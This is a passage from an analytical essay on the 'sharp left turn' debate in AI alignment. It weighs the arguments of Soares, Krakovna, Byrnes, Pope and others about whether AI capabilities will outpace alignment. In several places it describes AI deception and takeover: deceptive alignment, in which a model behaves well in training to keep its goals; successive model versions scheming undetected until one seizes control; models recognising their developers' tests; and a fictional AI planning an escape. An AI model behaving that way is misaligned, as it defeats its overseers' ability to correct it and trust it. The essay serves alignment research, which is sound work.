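Mikhail Samin, the reviewer who complained that people overlooked this part of Soares's post, tries to show how ordinary training could link the spread of abilities to the loss of alignment. He imagines a network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. At first the network is a loose collection of habits and rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. The parts that plan toward a long-term goal tend to earn more reward, so training strengthens them, and eventually the network works as a single coherent agent. This agent stores its goals differently from the old collection, so training can favour it without preserving the old goals. Alternatively, one part of the collection may outgrow the rest and bring its own goals with it.

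This directly answers the demand for a connection, since the same pressure makes the network more capable and replaces its goals. But training still scores behaviour, so the new agent has to earn at least as much reward as the collection it replaces, including on tasks where developers reward obedience. Its goals must therefore agree with the developers' on those tasks, or the agent must be pretending that they do. Samin doesn't say how likely either is.

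Samin also suggests that a distant, more coherent solution may be "visible to the gradient" and that the network may switch to it suddenly. But gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a distant solution only through a series of small improvements, and the coherent agent may keep some of the old goals along the way. Samin compares the switch to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples trains for a long time and then quickly starts to solve new ones. Grokking shows that an ability can arrive late and fast, but it can't show that goals change at the same moment, because no one was checking for goals in the networks that grokked addition.

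Researchers could test Samin's account by saving copies of a network throughout training, finding the point at which its planning becomes coherent, and comparing what the copies from before and after that point pursue in unfamiliar situations. Samin admits that he hasn't worked on the problem and doesn't understand it well.

### Learning that gradient descent doesn't control

Krakovna and her colleagues collected several mechanisms by which abilities could spread. In most of them, the system starts to learn by some means other than gradient descent. It might write notes to itself, search through possible ideas, delegate work to other systems, or find a general method of learning that replaces its separate tricks for each task. Even if developers limit its memory, its outputs may still change the world and come back to it as inputs. An explanation of step-by-step reasoning might let it do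 a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

Developers mostly align a network by adjusting its parameters, so they may not control learning that happens outside the parameters. Another researcher described an extreme case in which the network thinks, learns and plans for a billion subjective seconds, or almost 32 years, between gradient descent updates.

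Krakovna and colleagues also explain how abilities could jump. A system may improve steadily at many skills while one lagging skill keeps it from completing tasks that require them all. Suppose a project needs ten independent skills, and the system succeeds 99% of the time with nine of them but only 5% of the time with the tenth. It will complete the project about 5% of the time. Once the tenth skill reaches 95%, the system will complete it about 87% of the time, even though the other nine haven't changed. The lagging skill could be situational awareness, a system's understanding of what it is and how its developers train and use it.

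These mechanisms show how abilities could spread widely and faster than developers can react. But slow reactions matter only if something goes wrong, and the notes a system writes for itself may be good. Christiano argued that a model that is aligned when this kind of learning begins will try to keep its new ways of thinking aligned, and will treat any new danger as its own problem to solve.

In their first post, Krakovna and colleagues left the mechanisms for alignment failure to a later one. Their second post only partly supplies them. It examines a plan in which developers find a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to preserve those goals during the turn. The plan might fail because misaligned models are much more common than aligned ones, or because the model is bad at introspection and misses a subtle change in its own goals. These are ways alignment could fail, but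 most of them would be hazards in any attempt to align an AI. Krakovna and colleagues note that the arguments that training favours misaligned models show only that developers face a difficult task, and don't provide a mechanism for failure.

A commenter thought Krakovna and her coauthors had missed the main danger, which is that a system could keep the goals it always had through the turn and still stop doing what people want, because those goals never quite matched theirs. This is closer to what Soares's argument requires, since a wider range of options would expose a mismatch that was there from the start. Krakovna replied that she counted this problem as part of preserving goals, and that a model which really wanted to be helpful would ask people how to apply its goals to new situations. Another reader concluded that most of the work of alignment must then happen before the turn, which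 makes the turn itself less important for deciding what to do.

Developers can already measure some of this. One later reader pointed out that a language model can save knowledge, strategies and code in a database. An experimenter could freeze the model's parameters, let it accumulate notes, and record how much more it can do and whether it still stays within the limits it learned in training. The mechanism predicts large gains in ability, but a sharp left turn also requires those limits to fail as ability grows.

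### Ideas that build on one another

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes attributes open-ended progress to generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building further ideas on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. The program AlphaZero also improves by itself at chess, but it can use the rules to determine who has won. Software that checks formal proofs can provide similar feedback in mathematics. However, people built mathematics without such software, by developing a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. Byrnes thinks an AI with this sense could keep making progress in areas where results can't be checked automatically, such as law and military strategy.

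Byrnes distinguishes this kind of learning from the gains developers get by building bigger models. People 100,000 years ago made stone tools with much the same brains as people have now. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models didn't have all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could judge ideas fairly well, but outside training they had no good way to discard a false belief permanently and build on a better one.

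To explain the alignment failure, he points out that an AI which keeps discovering things also keeps changing its own circumstances, gaining options that neither it nor its developers thought of during training. As in *AGI ruin*, evidence corrects the AI's beliefs in each new field but not its aims.

Optimists answer that people can easily have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one, and an AI could learn that preference from him in advance. He agrees that a robust motive to obey or help would guide an AI through many different kinds of new situations. But he doubts that the motive will survive when the AI repeatedly changes the concepts it thinks with.

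The lack of any correction for aims explains why a motive that went astray would stay astray, but not what would lead it astray. Soares argues that this kind of thinking requires a mind to examine itself, which leads it to reinterpret its goals. Byrnes isn't sure whether he accepts this. He says this step is neither fine by default nor doomed, and that he would need to know more about how the AI worked.

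An experiment would have to leave a system running without new data or human help, confirm that its knowledge keeps growing, and then observe which of its newly discovered options it chooses. Byrnes told a commenter that systems that can't learn this way can't settle the question. On his account, researchers can start to get useful evidence only once the transition has begun.

### Karnofsky's attempt to extract the mechanism

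Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned Soares about that view at length in late 2022. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) is Karnofsky's account of the exchange, which Soares reviewed in full. It covers why alignment wouldn't keep up with capabilities, the point that the other accounts explain least. Karnofsky treated the chance of a huge, sudden gap in ability between AI systems and their supervisors as a separate disagreement.

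They discussed the question using an imaginary training scheme that Karnofsky picked because it looked fairly safe. Developers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 to predict text until it can do first-rate alignment research. They then use about ten rounds of reinforcement to make it act exactly like a researcher named Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of her should be safe.

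Soares pictures the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers, with training strengthening those that help predict what Alice does. The early ones are trivial, for example that Alice says her favourite colour is blue, or that after examining one neuron in a network she moves on to the next. These patterns stop helping when Alice has decoded every neuron and has to work out how they fit together. To predict her then, the model needs patterns such as asking what the larger purpose is, gaining more general knowledge, and removing obstacles. These habits would serve almost any goal, but without them the model produces work that resembles research and gets nowhere.

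Soares thinks the model would learn Alice's scruples much more slowly. Its training data contain many examples of people pursuing goals, but few of people refusing to do terrible things in very strange situations. Alice's good behaviour is also weak evidence of her motives. Even someone who wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be an ineffective way to do it. Once the model is working beyond its training, it can notice and correct mistakes in how it pursues goals because they make it fail, but flaws in its scruples don't cause similar failures that would lead it to correct them.

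Suppose we add small random errors to both the system's reasoning and its goal in the toy model. The pull toward x* limits the reasoning errors, but the errors in the goal accumulate. After n errors of size s, the goal is typically about s√n from where it started, so 100 errors move it about 10 times as far as one. How much this drift matters depends on the size of the errors and on whether the system tries to correct them, as Christiano expects an aligned system to do.

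Karnofsky introduced the account by writing that it is "not really possible to give a real mechanistic explanation" and that he could only try a rough sketch. Soares broadly endorsed that part of the write-up. So the critics are right that the account lacks a full mechanism, at least for the alignment failure, although Karnofsky's sketch is much more specific than Soares's original post.

Karnofsky wasn't convinced. He thought an AI might do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and never reflecting on its goals, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to prevent egregious acts. A commenter on Karnofsky's post explained how reflection might cause trouble. Good researchers who get stuck ask why they wanted a result and whether they can get what they need some other way. An AI that does this with its main goals will tend to find loopholes, especially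 where its aims differ from the ones its developers intended. The commenter gave the argument less weight than Soares did because they disagreed about what makes research slow. On the commenter's reading, Soares thinks it is noticing that an idea is wrong and letting it go, while the commenter thought it was finding ideas that are right.

Soares was about 85% confident in his view, and when Karnofsky asked where the confidence came from, he described a game he had played against himself. One player proposes a way the AI would go wrong after training. The other names a situation in the training data that would have corrected it, the first player comes up with a subtler failure, and so on. He admitted that the players make everything up and can hardly agree on whose examples are less believable. Karnofsky allowed that someone who studied the matter in far more detail might become about 70%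 confident in Soares's view.

Karnofsky and Soares also discussed what would change their minds. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should reconsider if AIs built much like existing ones became the main contributors to good alignment papers while still reasoning badly about simple things or showing few signs of reflection. The papers would have to be about as good as the weaker ones on a list of respected work. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares thought such clear signals were possible but was less optimistic about getting one, since he considers a lot of the alignment work that others admire to be hopeless. Still, the proposal ties the mechanism to something people can observe before a disaster, as Barnett had asked.

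### Knowing the result without the moves

Some defenders deny that they need a mechanism. They point out that anyone can predict that Stockfish 16, a chess program far stronger than any person, will beat a human opponent, even though nobody can predict its moves. One of Barnett's readers called this a classic MIRI example and asked him why he didn't accept it.

The forecast about Stockfish is sound because strong programs have played many games, and chess ratings turn those results into expected scores. A player rated D points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point, so a player with an 800-point lead should score about 0.99 points per game. We also know the program's goal is to win, because its programmers designed it that way.

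Barnett replied that the comparison takes for granted most of what is in dispute, because the rules of chess settle questions that are still open for people and an AGI. He asked why the two should be playing a zero-sum game, and why all of humanity should form one side and all AIs the other. The AGI might not be an agent, or might not want this kind of victory. It is also unclear what would count as winning, since an AGI that ends up with more resources than people is very different from one that kills them.

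A defender could use the attractor argument to fill in the missing assumptions, but then the forecast depends on a mechanism again. The chess example also suggests only that we would lose to a much more capable opponent, whereas to support the sharp left turn, Soares has to show that a system which was on our side becomes an opponent as it gets more capable. The equivalent in chess would be a program designed to let children win that begins to beat them once it is strong enough. Nothing in the record of computer chess leads us to expect that. If somebody reversed Stockfish's objective, it would play just as skilfully to lose, and a faster computer would only make it better at losing. But programmers write down a chess program's objective, while developers can only shape a neural network's goals through training, so we can't infer from chess whether those goals would hold up as well.

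## The objection that one name covers several claims

The mechanism of an event is hard to find when people disagree about what the event is. Byrnes expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years. The commenter he was discussing it with said that the words "sharp left turn" suggested something getting out of control overnight. They were using one name for two events of very different lengths, and a process that explains one may not explain the other.

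Some critics suspect defenders of the theory of equivocating, that is, of using an expression in two senses as if it had only one. This would be a worse fault than using a loose label. The critics worry that defenders argue for a modest claim when challenged and then draw conclusions that only a bolder claim supports.

Suppose a surveyor tells a couple that the roof of a house will fail. They say it looks sound, and he replies that every roof needs repair eventually, which they can hardly deny. He then advises them not to buy the house because the roof could collapse while they sleep. He used "fail" to mean "need repair" when he defended the claim and "collapse" when he gave his advice, perhaps without noticing the change.

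The charge of equivocation holds only if the meaning shifts within one person's argument. If one defender expects a sudden turn and another a slow one, they disagree, but neither has equivocated.

### Krakovna's numbered claims

In August 2022, Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong split the prediction into three main claims and two optional ones. Claim 1 is that some AI system will perform impressively and also do well in new domains without special tuning. They include this because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it must have picked up the ability while training for something else. Claims 1a and 1b, the optional ones, raise the level of risk. Claim 2 is that alignment methods that worked before will fail during the transition. Claim 3 is that people can't intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but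 still can't make enough progress on alignment.

The strong reading of the sharp left turn includes all five claims. The weak reading leaves out the optional claims and uses a weaker version of claim 2.

| Claim | Weak reading | Strong reading | What follows in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Abilities generalize far, to many domains | Needed | Needed | Test systems for dangerous abilities that nobody trained |
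| 1a (optional). Abilities in different domains generalize at the same time | Not needed | Needed | Don't count on a system that excels at alignment research while it is still harmless elsewhere |
| 1b (optional). The change is an abrupt transition | Not needed | Needed | Have precautions ready beforehand, since warning signs may come too late |
| 2. Earlier alignment methods fail | Needed in part: some methods prove insufficient | Needed in full: only a different kind of method will work | Weak: strengthen existing methods and add to them. Strong: look for new ones |
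| 3. People can't intervene in time | Needed | Needed | Prepare ways to slow or stop development |

Krakovna and her colleagues trace most of these claims to numbered items in *AGI ruin*. They cite the item on gains in ability arriving together for claim 1a, and the item on people's failure to coordinate to avoid AGI for claim 3. They list no argument from *AGI ruin* for claim 1b. They describe ways an abrupt transition could happen, but this is weaker support than a reason to expect one.

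Even claim 1 has more than one version. A commenter said that humans already do what it describes, which suggests that someone could build a machine that does too. Another participant agreed, but thought the claim should be worded to say that developers are likely to find and build such a design, since possibility alone wouldn't justify the forecast.

An abrupt change and the failure of old methods can also occur separately. One optimist pointed out that the field moved from MuZero, a program that learns games by trial and error, to language models without any large break in the trend of test scores. The optimist agreed that the two designs can be very different for alignment, but thought that several safety methods would transfer between them. Methods could also fail during steady progress. A model that improves steadily might one day become just good enough to recognise its developers'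 tests, and from then on they would learn very little from its results.

*Continuity assumptions*, a post about these disagreements, distinguishes continuity in takeoff (the period in which AI overtakes people) from continuity in generality. Someone could expect a smooth takeoff and a sudden jump in generality, but according to the post, the two assumptions are strongly correlated in practice. One defender of the sharp left turn disputed that all his views came from a general belief in jumps. He said he merely lacked a strong belief that everything is continuous, just as he lacked a strong belief that everything is purple.

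### What the difference amounts to

An example with invented probabilities shows how far apart the two readings can be. Each is the probability that a claim is true, given that the claims before it are true.

On the weak reading, suppose there is a 0.8 chance that abilities generalize far, a 0.7 chance that some existing methods then prove insufficient, and a 0.5 chance that people can't fix this in time. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

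The strong reading uses the same 0.8 and the same 0.5 chance that people can't intervene. It also requires that abilities in different domains generalize together (a 0.5 chance), that they do so abruptly (0.3), and that earlier methods stop working altogether (0.3). The result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.018, so the weak reading is more than fifteen times as likely.

The last factor is probably too low for the strong reading, because people would have less room for correction if that reading were true. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.9 gives about 0.032. An abrupt jump might also make old methods more likely to fail completely, and raising that factor from 0.3 to 0.6 as well gives about 0.065, which is still less than a quarter of 0.28. The strong reading can never be more probable than the weak one, because anything that made the strong reading true would also make the weak one true.

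The choice of reading also changes what people should do. Suppose better versions of existing methods would prevent half of the disasters that don't fit the strong reading, and none of those that do. If the total risk is 28%, and disasters that fit the strong reading account for 3 percentage points of it, this work lowers the total to about 16%. Someone who thought every disaster would fit the strong reading would expect the same work to achieve nothing, and would advise researchers to do something else.

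### Whether Soares's turn is abrupt

Soares often writes as if the change will be fast. Abilities "leap forward" in one passage and "quickly improve" in another, and a sharp turn is a sudden one. But he gives no speed when he introduces the term, saying that the turn comes as systems start to work very well in domains far from their training, including domains that would let them reshape the world. His summary at the end also makes the failure of alignment depend on how well abilities generalize and doesn't mention how quickly.

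In a footnote, Soares treats recursive self-improvement, the best-known reason to expect a very fast change, as only one way the sharp left turn could happen. His comparison with humanity doesn't settle how fast the turn would be. Humans appeared very quickly by evolutionary standards, but they existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built an aircraft, and airspeed is one of the measures on which he says humans broke from the earlier trend.

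The next footnote makes the term harder to pin down. Soares had just said that the turn meant something like intelligence general enough to be dangerous. He now says that "full superintelligence without a sharp left turn" would convince him he was wrong, though too late to be useful. If the turn were only dangerous intelligence, superintelligence without it would be a contradiction. The turn in the second footnote must therefore include a sudden jump, a failure of alignment or both, and he doesn't specify which.

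Soares is also inconsistent about how much alignment will fail. In one sentence he writes that "the alignment falls apart", and in another that the slide toward greater capability is "liable to break a bunch of" the system's alignment properties. In his follow-up post, he again writes that the turn seems likely to break "a bunch" of them. If only some properties break, developers still have the others to build on.

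This second ambiguity matters more than the one about speed because Soares's conclusion depends on it. He thinks nearly all current research either assumes the problem away or deals with something else. That follows if existing methods are the wrong kind of thing, as in the strong version of claim 2. But if some of them merely fall short, people trying to strengthen them are working on the problem. The speed of the transition makes little difference to his conclusion, since a method of the wrong kind will fail whether the transition is fast or slow.

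Still, Soares doesn't argue the way the surveyor does. His post states the bold claim openly, saying several times that alignment will "predictably" fail, and he doesn't switch to a modest claim when he discusses objections. The text does show that he hadn't settled what the name covers, and he might well have admitted this, given how unhappy he was with the draft.

### Would gradual progress help?

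Readers noticed the uncertainty at once, and one asked whether the sharp left turn was a crux for Soares, meaning that his overall view would change if he were wrong about it. The reader argued that if abilities grow gradually, developers can keep training a system as it enters new territory and correct each mistake before the next gain. The reader acknowledged that beyond some level of ability, people could no longer tell whether a system's outputs were good, and that a careless developer could always abandon the gradual approach. But the reader still wanted to know how much safer humanity would be if it could magically scale up AI as gradually as Soares liked.

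Another reader called the turn's sharpness a major crux because many alignment proposals rely on an AI that is slightly smarter than people but not yet dangerous. A sharp enough turn would carry AI past that stage almost immediately.

The defender who compared abilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup seemed to agree that speed matters. In his analogy, an aligned system is an object that carries the teacup as it rolls rapidly into the canyon, and the cup will probably break on the way. The cup might survive if someone carried it down slowly. But he also called the turn an "extreme change", which could refer to its size rather than its speed.

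Another defender believed that progress would be discontinuous but denied that Yudkowsky's argument depends on it. In this defender's view, the argument depends on the order in which abilities arrive. People who hope to get through safely need an AI to become capable of some decisive action that ends the danger before it becomes capable of killing everyone. If the dangerous ability comes first, it doesn't help that both grow smoothly. The defender suggested that optimists should name an action that an AI could perform while it was useful enough and still safe, so that the two sides could argue about that case.

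This is a real argument for worrying about gradual progress, but it neither relies on the strong reading nor supports it. Someone persuaded by it has a reason to look for useful abilities that come early, which would be a waste of time if all abilities arrived together.

Critics also choose among the readings. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope takes his opponents to be predicting that AIs' abilities will explode within a tiny span of training, as human civilization did within a tiny span of evolution. A commenter objected that this wasn't the argument, pointing out that Soares's post doesn't mention gradient descent and that AI systems will probably gain many abilities by other means long before any sharp left turn. Even if Pope is right that no explosion is coming, that doesn't refute the weak reading, because abilities could still gradually outpace alignment.

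In his review on the Alignment Forum, Samin writes that a coherent agent might take over a network gradually or suddenly, and that it may lose the old goals either way. His version is therefore a claim about why alignment fails, and it doesn't depend on the change being abrupt.

### What Krakovna and Byrnes keep

In a later review of her post, Krakovna still endorsed the breakdown and said that writing it had helped her understand the threat model better, "or at all". But she now thought the sharp left turn was a special case of a broader threat model that she and others had described as a consensus among safety researchers. The broader model includes claims 1 and 3, but it doesn't require abilities to spread simultaneously or abruptly, and it doesn't include claim 2 as she had stated it.

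Krakovna thought the broader model probably does need a weaker version of claim 2, because it includes deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its goals. This can succeed only if some safety method misses the deception. For example, researchers might examine the inside of the network and fail to recognise deceptive reasoning. Under the strong version of claim 2, methods fail because they are fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems, but Krakovna expected most failures to detect deception to have other causes.

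If she is right, a defender who retreats to the weak reading gives up most of what made the sharp left turn distinctive. The weak reading still describes a serious risk, but many researchers already accepted that risk, including some whose work Soares had dismissed as missing the problem.

Byrnes defines the sharp left turn differently. He told a commenter that the problems he means by the term would definitely go away if AIs shared their human supervisors' concepts, powers and ways of thinking at every step, and the supervisors continually realigned them. He called that assumption dubious. He added that people could still die because an alignment method failed for other reasons or because people failed to coordinate, but he wouldn't count either as a sharp left turn.

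His condition concerns the gap between an AI and whoever supervises it, so slow progress helps only if the supervisors keep up. This gap also explains part of the disagreement over whether abilities or alignment generalize further. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes suggests that the two camps assume different amounts of autonomy and supervision. Each camp could be right about the case it has in mind, because an AI that learns alone for a year is different from one that people correct every day.

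### The restatements of 2025

The fullest recent statement of the wider case is the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its division between "before" and "after" raises the same question about abruptness, though the book isn't built around the sharp left turn. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that their case relied on an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AIs build better AIs, and that they hardly defended this assumption. If progress is continuous, she argued, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

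Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but that the core argument doesn't need one. Even if abilities grow relatively slowly, he thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the book's fictional AI to become vastly superintelligent only after it has disempowered humanity. Harms also denied that continuous progress has to be slow, since forecasters have projected an intelligence explosion by smoothly extending existing trends.

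Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help them deflect it, but they get only one attempt because failure would kill everyone. That would be true even if the job were familiar. He accepts that researchers can learn from weaker AIs, but he doesn't count this as practice on an AI that could take over. He finds it hard to judge whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble current ones.

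The book also leaves the number of AIs more open than Soares's 2022 post did. In the post, Soares imagined one system that more or less singlehandedly threatens the world. A reader objected that the comparison with human evolution instead suggests a large population of AIs, because it took a whole species, not a single ape, to outcompete all the other animals. In the passages Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for thousands of superhuman AIs and say it is hard to predict whether one will dominate.

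The later statements widen the claim about speed and number, since more possible futures would make it true. Harms makes the claim about alignment methods more modest. Collier had described Yudkowsky as thinking that present alignment work is irrelevant, but Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would call it insufficient, which is the weak version of claim 2.

These changes should make the claim easier to believe, but they also make a confident forecast of extinction harder to support. A slow arrival gives people time to respond, and having many AIs gives them more chances to catch one misbehaving. For the weak reading's three claims to have a combined probability of 95%, they must average about 98% each. William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book, asked in the discussion under Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how anyone could be so sure that current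 work won't be enough, even with help from near-human-level AIs.

Clara Collier also answered Harms. She conceded that she should have been more careful about the intelligence explosion, but still thought the book's argument needed a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it forms a plan to escape and take over. A reader replied that Sable just has more of the same general abilities as before. Collier asked why the lessons from earlier models' failures wouldn't then help to contain it. Without a radical break, she found the case plausible but couldn't see how it could be certain.

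### Where the charge holds

The charge of equivocation comes up repeatedly in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a LessWrong post that collects reactions to the book. ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion.) Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, complains that his opponents "constantly vacillate" between saying that something is true and that it would be true even if abilities grew gradually. He had been trying to discuss only the gradual case.

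The post also repeats Christiano's sharper version of the objection, which MacAskill had quoted. Christiano says that Yudkowsky often equivocates between the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. The first doesn't imply the second, since a surgeon gets one attempt at a particular operation but has usually practised on simpler cases.

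Harms separates the two claims, so the objection doesn't apply to him. He defends only the first, and adds that the lessons from weaker systems may not be enough. MacAskill replies that people will approach superintelligence in stages. Humans would align an AI just short of AGI, use its help to align an AGI, and then use both AIs to align the next system. This could also meet Byrnes's condition, because the supervisors would become more capable along with the systems they supervise.

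One commenter on the post tried to explain how smooth progress could lead to a sudden disaster. In this scenario, every version of an AI has been scheming unnoticed for some time. Its abilities improve steadily, and its developers think their training works. The first version able to take over does so, and for the developers everything changes at once. Another commenter compared this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which was caused by a seal that failed in the cold. Engineers can improve a seal gradually, but on launch day it either holds back the hot gas or doesn't.

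This account coherently explains how a sharp break could happen without a sharp jump in abilities, which answers the complaint that gradual progress and sudden disaster can't go together. However, it assumes that the earlier versions were already scheming and that every test missed it. The post's author replied that scheming is an assumption rather than a fact, and that near certainty of doom would require every step in such a scenario to be well over 90% likely.

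A last exchange, in the discussion under Bensinger's reply, comes closest to the surveyor's advice. Bensinger had argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that a 10% chance of ruin was neither the book's claim nor what he had criticized. In an earlier conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger had said that MIRI cares far more about measures such as monitoring computing hardware, and about whether a halt would be good in principle, than about whether the risk is 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims matter most for decisions, but said that the book emphasized a much stronger claim, which he thought it failed to justify.

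A chance of ruin of at least 10% is a good reason to monitor hardware and prepare for a halt. MacAskill favours giving society such options, along with many other measures that would each help a little. But Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate worldwide halt and treat the alternatives as close to useless. A 10% risk alone can't show that, so they also need a reason to think that improving existing methods won't significantly lower the risk, which is the strong version of claim 2.

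## The objection that the analogies assume the conclusion

Soares looks for such a reason in human evolution, which he calls "the one real example of intelligence being developed". Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, because no ape can reason about genes. Modern humans can, but that didn't become their reason for eating or having sex. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who made them calculate the genetic value of a meal instead of enjoying it.

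Natural selection favours organisms that pass on many copies of their genes, including the copies that their relatives carry. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness, or fitness for short. Written out as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for fitness.
2. Their descendants became generally able.
3. Those descendants do not pursue fitness.
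4. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects produced this result.
5. Therefore, an AI that becomes generally able through training will not pursue the goal its developers trained it for.

Some critics dispute premises 1 and 3, but the argument depends mostly on premise 4, because the others are only about humans. People who doubt the conclusion will doubt premise 4 too, unless someone gives them a separate reason to accept it.

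Pessimists do give some reasons for the analogies. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky applies his point about uncorrected aims to both natural selection and gradient descent, since both repeatedly score behaviour and favour whatever raises the score. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist adds that AI has advanced through general optimization methods and more computing power, without a deeper understanding of thought, and that gradient descent does the real engineering.

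Someone with no opinion about AI risk could accept both points, so the analogy isn't strictly circular. But two processes can share these features and still produce different aims. The most serious objections concern other factors in the human case.

### What selection did that training doesn't

Soares uses evolution to argue both that AI abilities will leap and that alignment will fail. Quintin Pope challenges the two arguments separately in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

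Pope explains the human leap by culture. In most species, an animal learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes a species' genes slightly each generation. Humans also hand down knowledge. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that is still more than 100,000 updates for each one that selection makes. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until people could pass on what they learned. Then a huge amount of learning that had always been wasted became useful.

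To repeat this, AI developers would have to put a model through billions of steps of learning, delete it, make one small change to its design and start again. Instead, they use most of their computing power on one large training run. Pope doubts that all the tuning OpenAI did for GPT-4 used as much computing as the final run. He grants that developers train each new model from scratch, but each one also uses several times as much computing as the last. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest one, so starting over would waste little computing.

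Pope compares people who draw lessons from evolution to car makers who worry because cars from a rival firm, EVO-Inc., sometimes explode. Those cars explode because the insane space clowns who run the firm use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers may have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire, but they can't learn anything about that from the landmines.

Soares listed this objection among the usual replies in his 2022 post but didn't answer it. The reply suggested that culture gave humans their advantage and that nothing inside an existing culture could gain the same advantage. In an essay published the following April, Pope added a mechanism and a rough calculation.

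The parable works only if we know what caused the explosions, so Pope's argument depends on his having found the cause of the human leap. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope has found only part of it. Pope explains how humans transmit ideas but leaves out how they select ideas and build on them, which Byrnes considers just as necessary. Language models already take in ideas on an enormous scale, but a model that works something out in a session and then loses it resembles one of Pope's animals. If developers found a good way for models to keep such knowledge, some learning that is now wasted would become useful, though neither writer estimates how much.

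Pope thinks rapid progress could still happen if AIs contribute to AI research, or if they seek out new training data for themselves. He considers the second route riskier because strange feedback loops could carry an AI away from human values. He also admits that this route resembles cultural development more closely. But he expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave room for experiments.

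Pope also proposes an experiment that anyone can run. He pairs each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent advances in ability, and predicts that in none of the 88 pairs will the advance catastrophically interfere with the technique. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new design may require new tools. This is the kind of early forecast that Barnett wanted from MIRI. But the eleven advances are engineering improvements, such as better rules for choosing a model's size and more efficient arithmetic. Even if the alignment techniques still worked after all of them, we would know little about how well they work in a system that keeps discovering new options.

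Pope's other argument, which concerns goals, is that each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. Someone today who prefers ice cream to roots is a new training run on different data, though we tend to picture humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern world. Anyone who compares our ancestors with people today is therefore comparing two systems with different training, whereas the sharp left turn is about one system that meets new situations.

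The distinction is sound, but it helps Pope less with AIs that keep learning after their release. A man who first hears of contraception at thirty can understand its uses with the brain he already has. Pope would say that the man's brain is still in training, since people learn all their lives. An AI that keeps learning while it works would also still be in training, and its developers would want to know whether what it learns changes its aims.

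### Upbringing as the closer comparison

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in their Mechanize essay that gradient descent controls a network more finely than the genome controls a brain, so a child's upbringing is the closer comparison to training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits of information. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, or more than 15,000 for every bit in the genome. Selection can therefore influence what people want only indirectly, through the general plan of the brain and a set of rewards and drives, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network directly.

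A reader of Soares's post made a related point about anatomy. Evolution could make primates more intelligent mostly by enlarging the cortex, but making the smarter animals care about fitness would have required rewiring older parts of the brain, which was much harder. In a neural network, training shapes both abilities and aims within the same architecture, so this reason for a gap between them doesn't apply.

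Another reader asked Soares whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing intelligence. If it does, the "one real example" is one of billions, and most of them turn out reasonably well. Most people come to share many of their parents' values, though no parent ever specified those values completely.

But people can also choose to compare AI training with raising a child because they like the answer it gives. Children are born with social instincts that make them care what others think of them, while a network has only what its developers give it. Parents also rarely raise a child who could overpower everyone else in the world. Even Pope, who prefers to compare AI training with learning in a single lifetime, says that this comparison isn't very informative and that evolution merely sets a "stupidly low bar" for it to beat.

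### Which differences a proposal uses

The reader who asked about children also raised an objection that applies to any bare analogy. AI development will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and any solution to alignment will have to exploit at least one of the differences. An analogy that doesn't say which differences matter therefore can't help us tell whether a proposal exploits one well.

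This is damaging because Soares uses the sharp left turn to judge research plans. Suppose one team proposes to inspect a network's aims during training, and another proposes only to reward good behaviour. The second plan is fairly similar to what evolution did and the first is not, yet someone relying on the analogy alone would judge both plans the same way.

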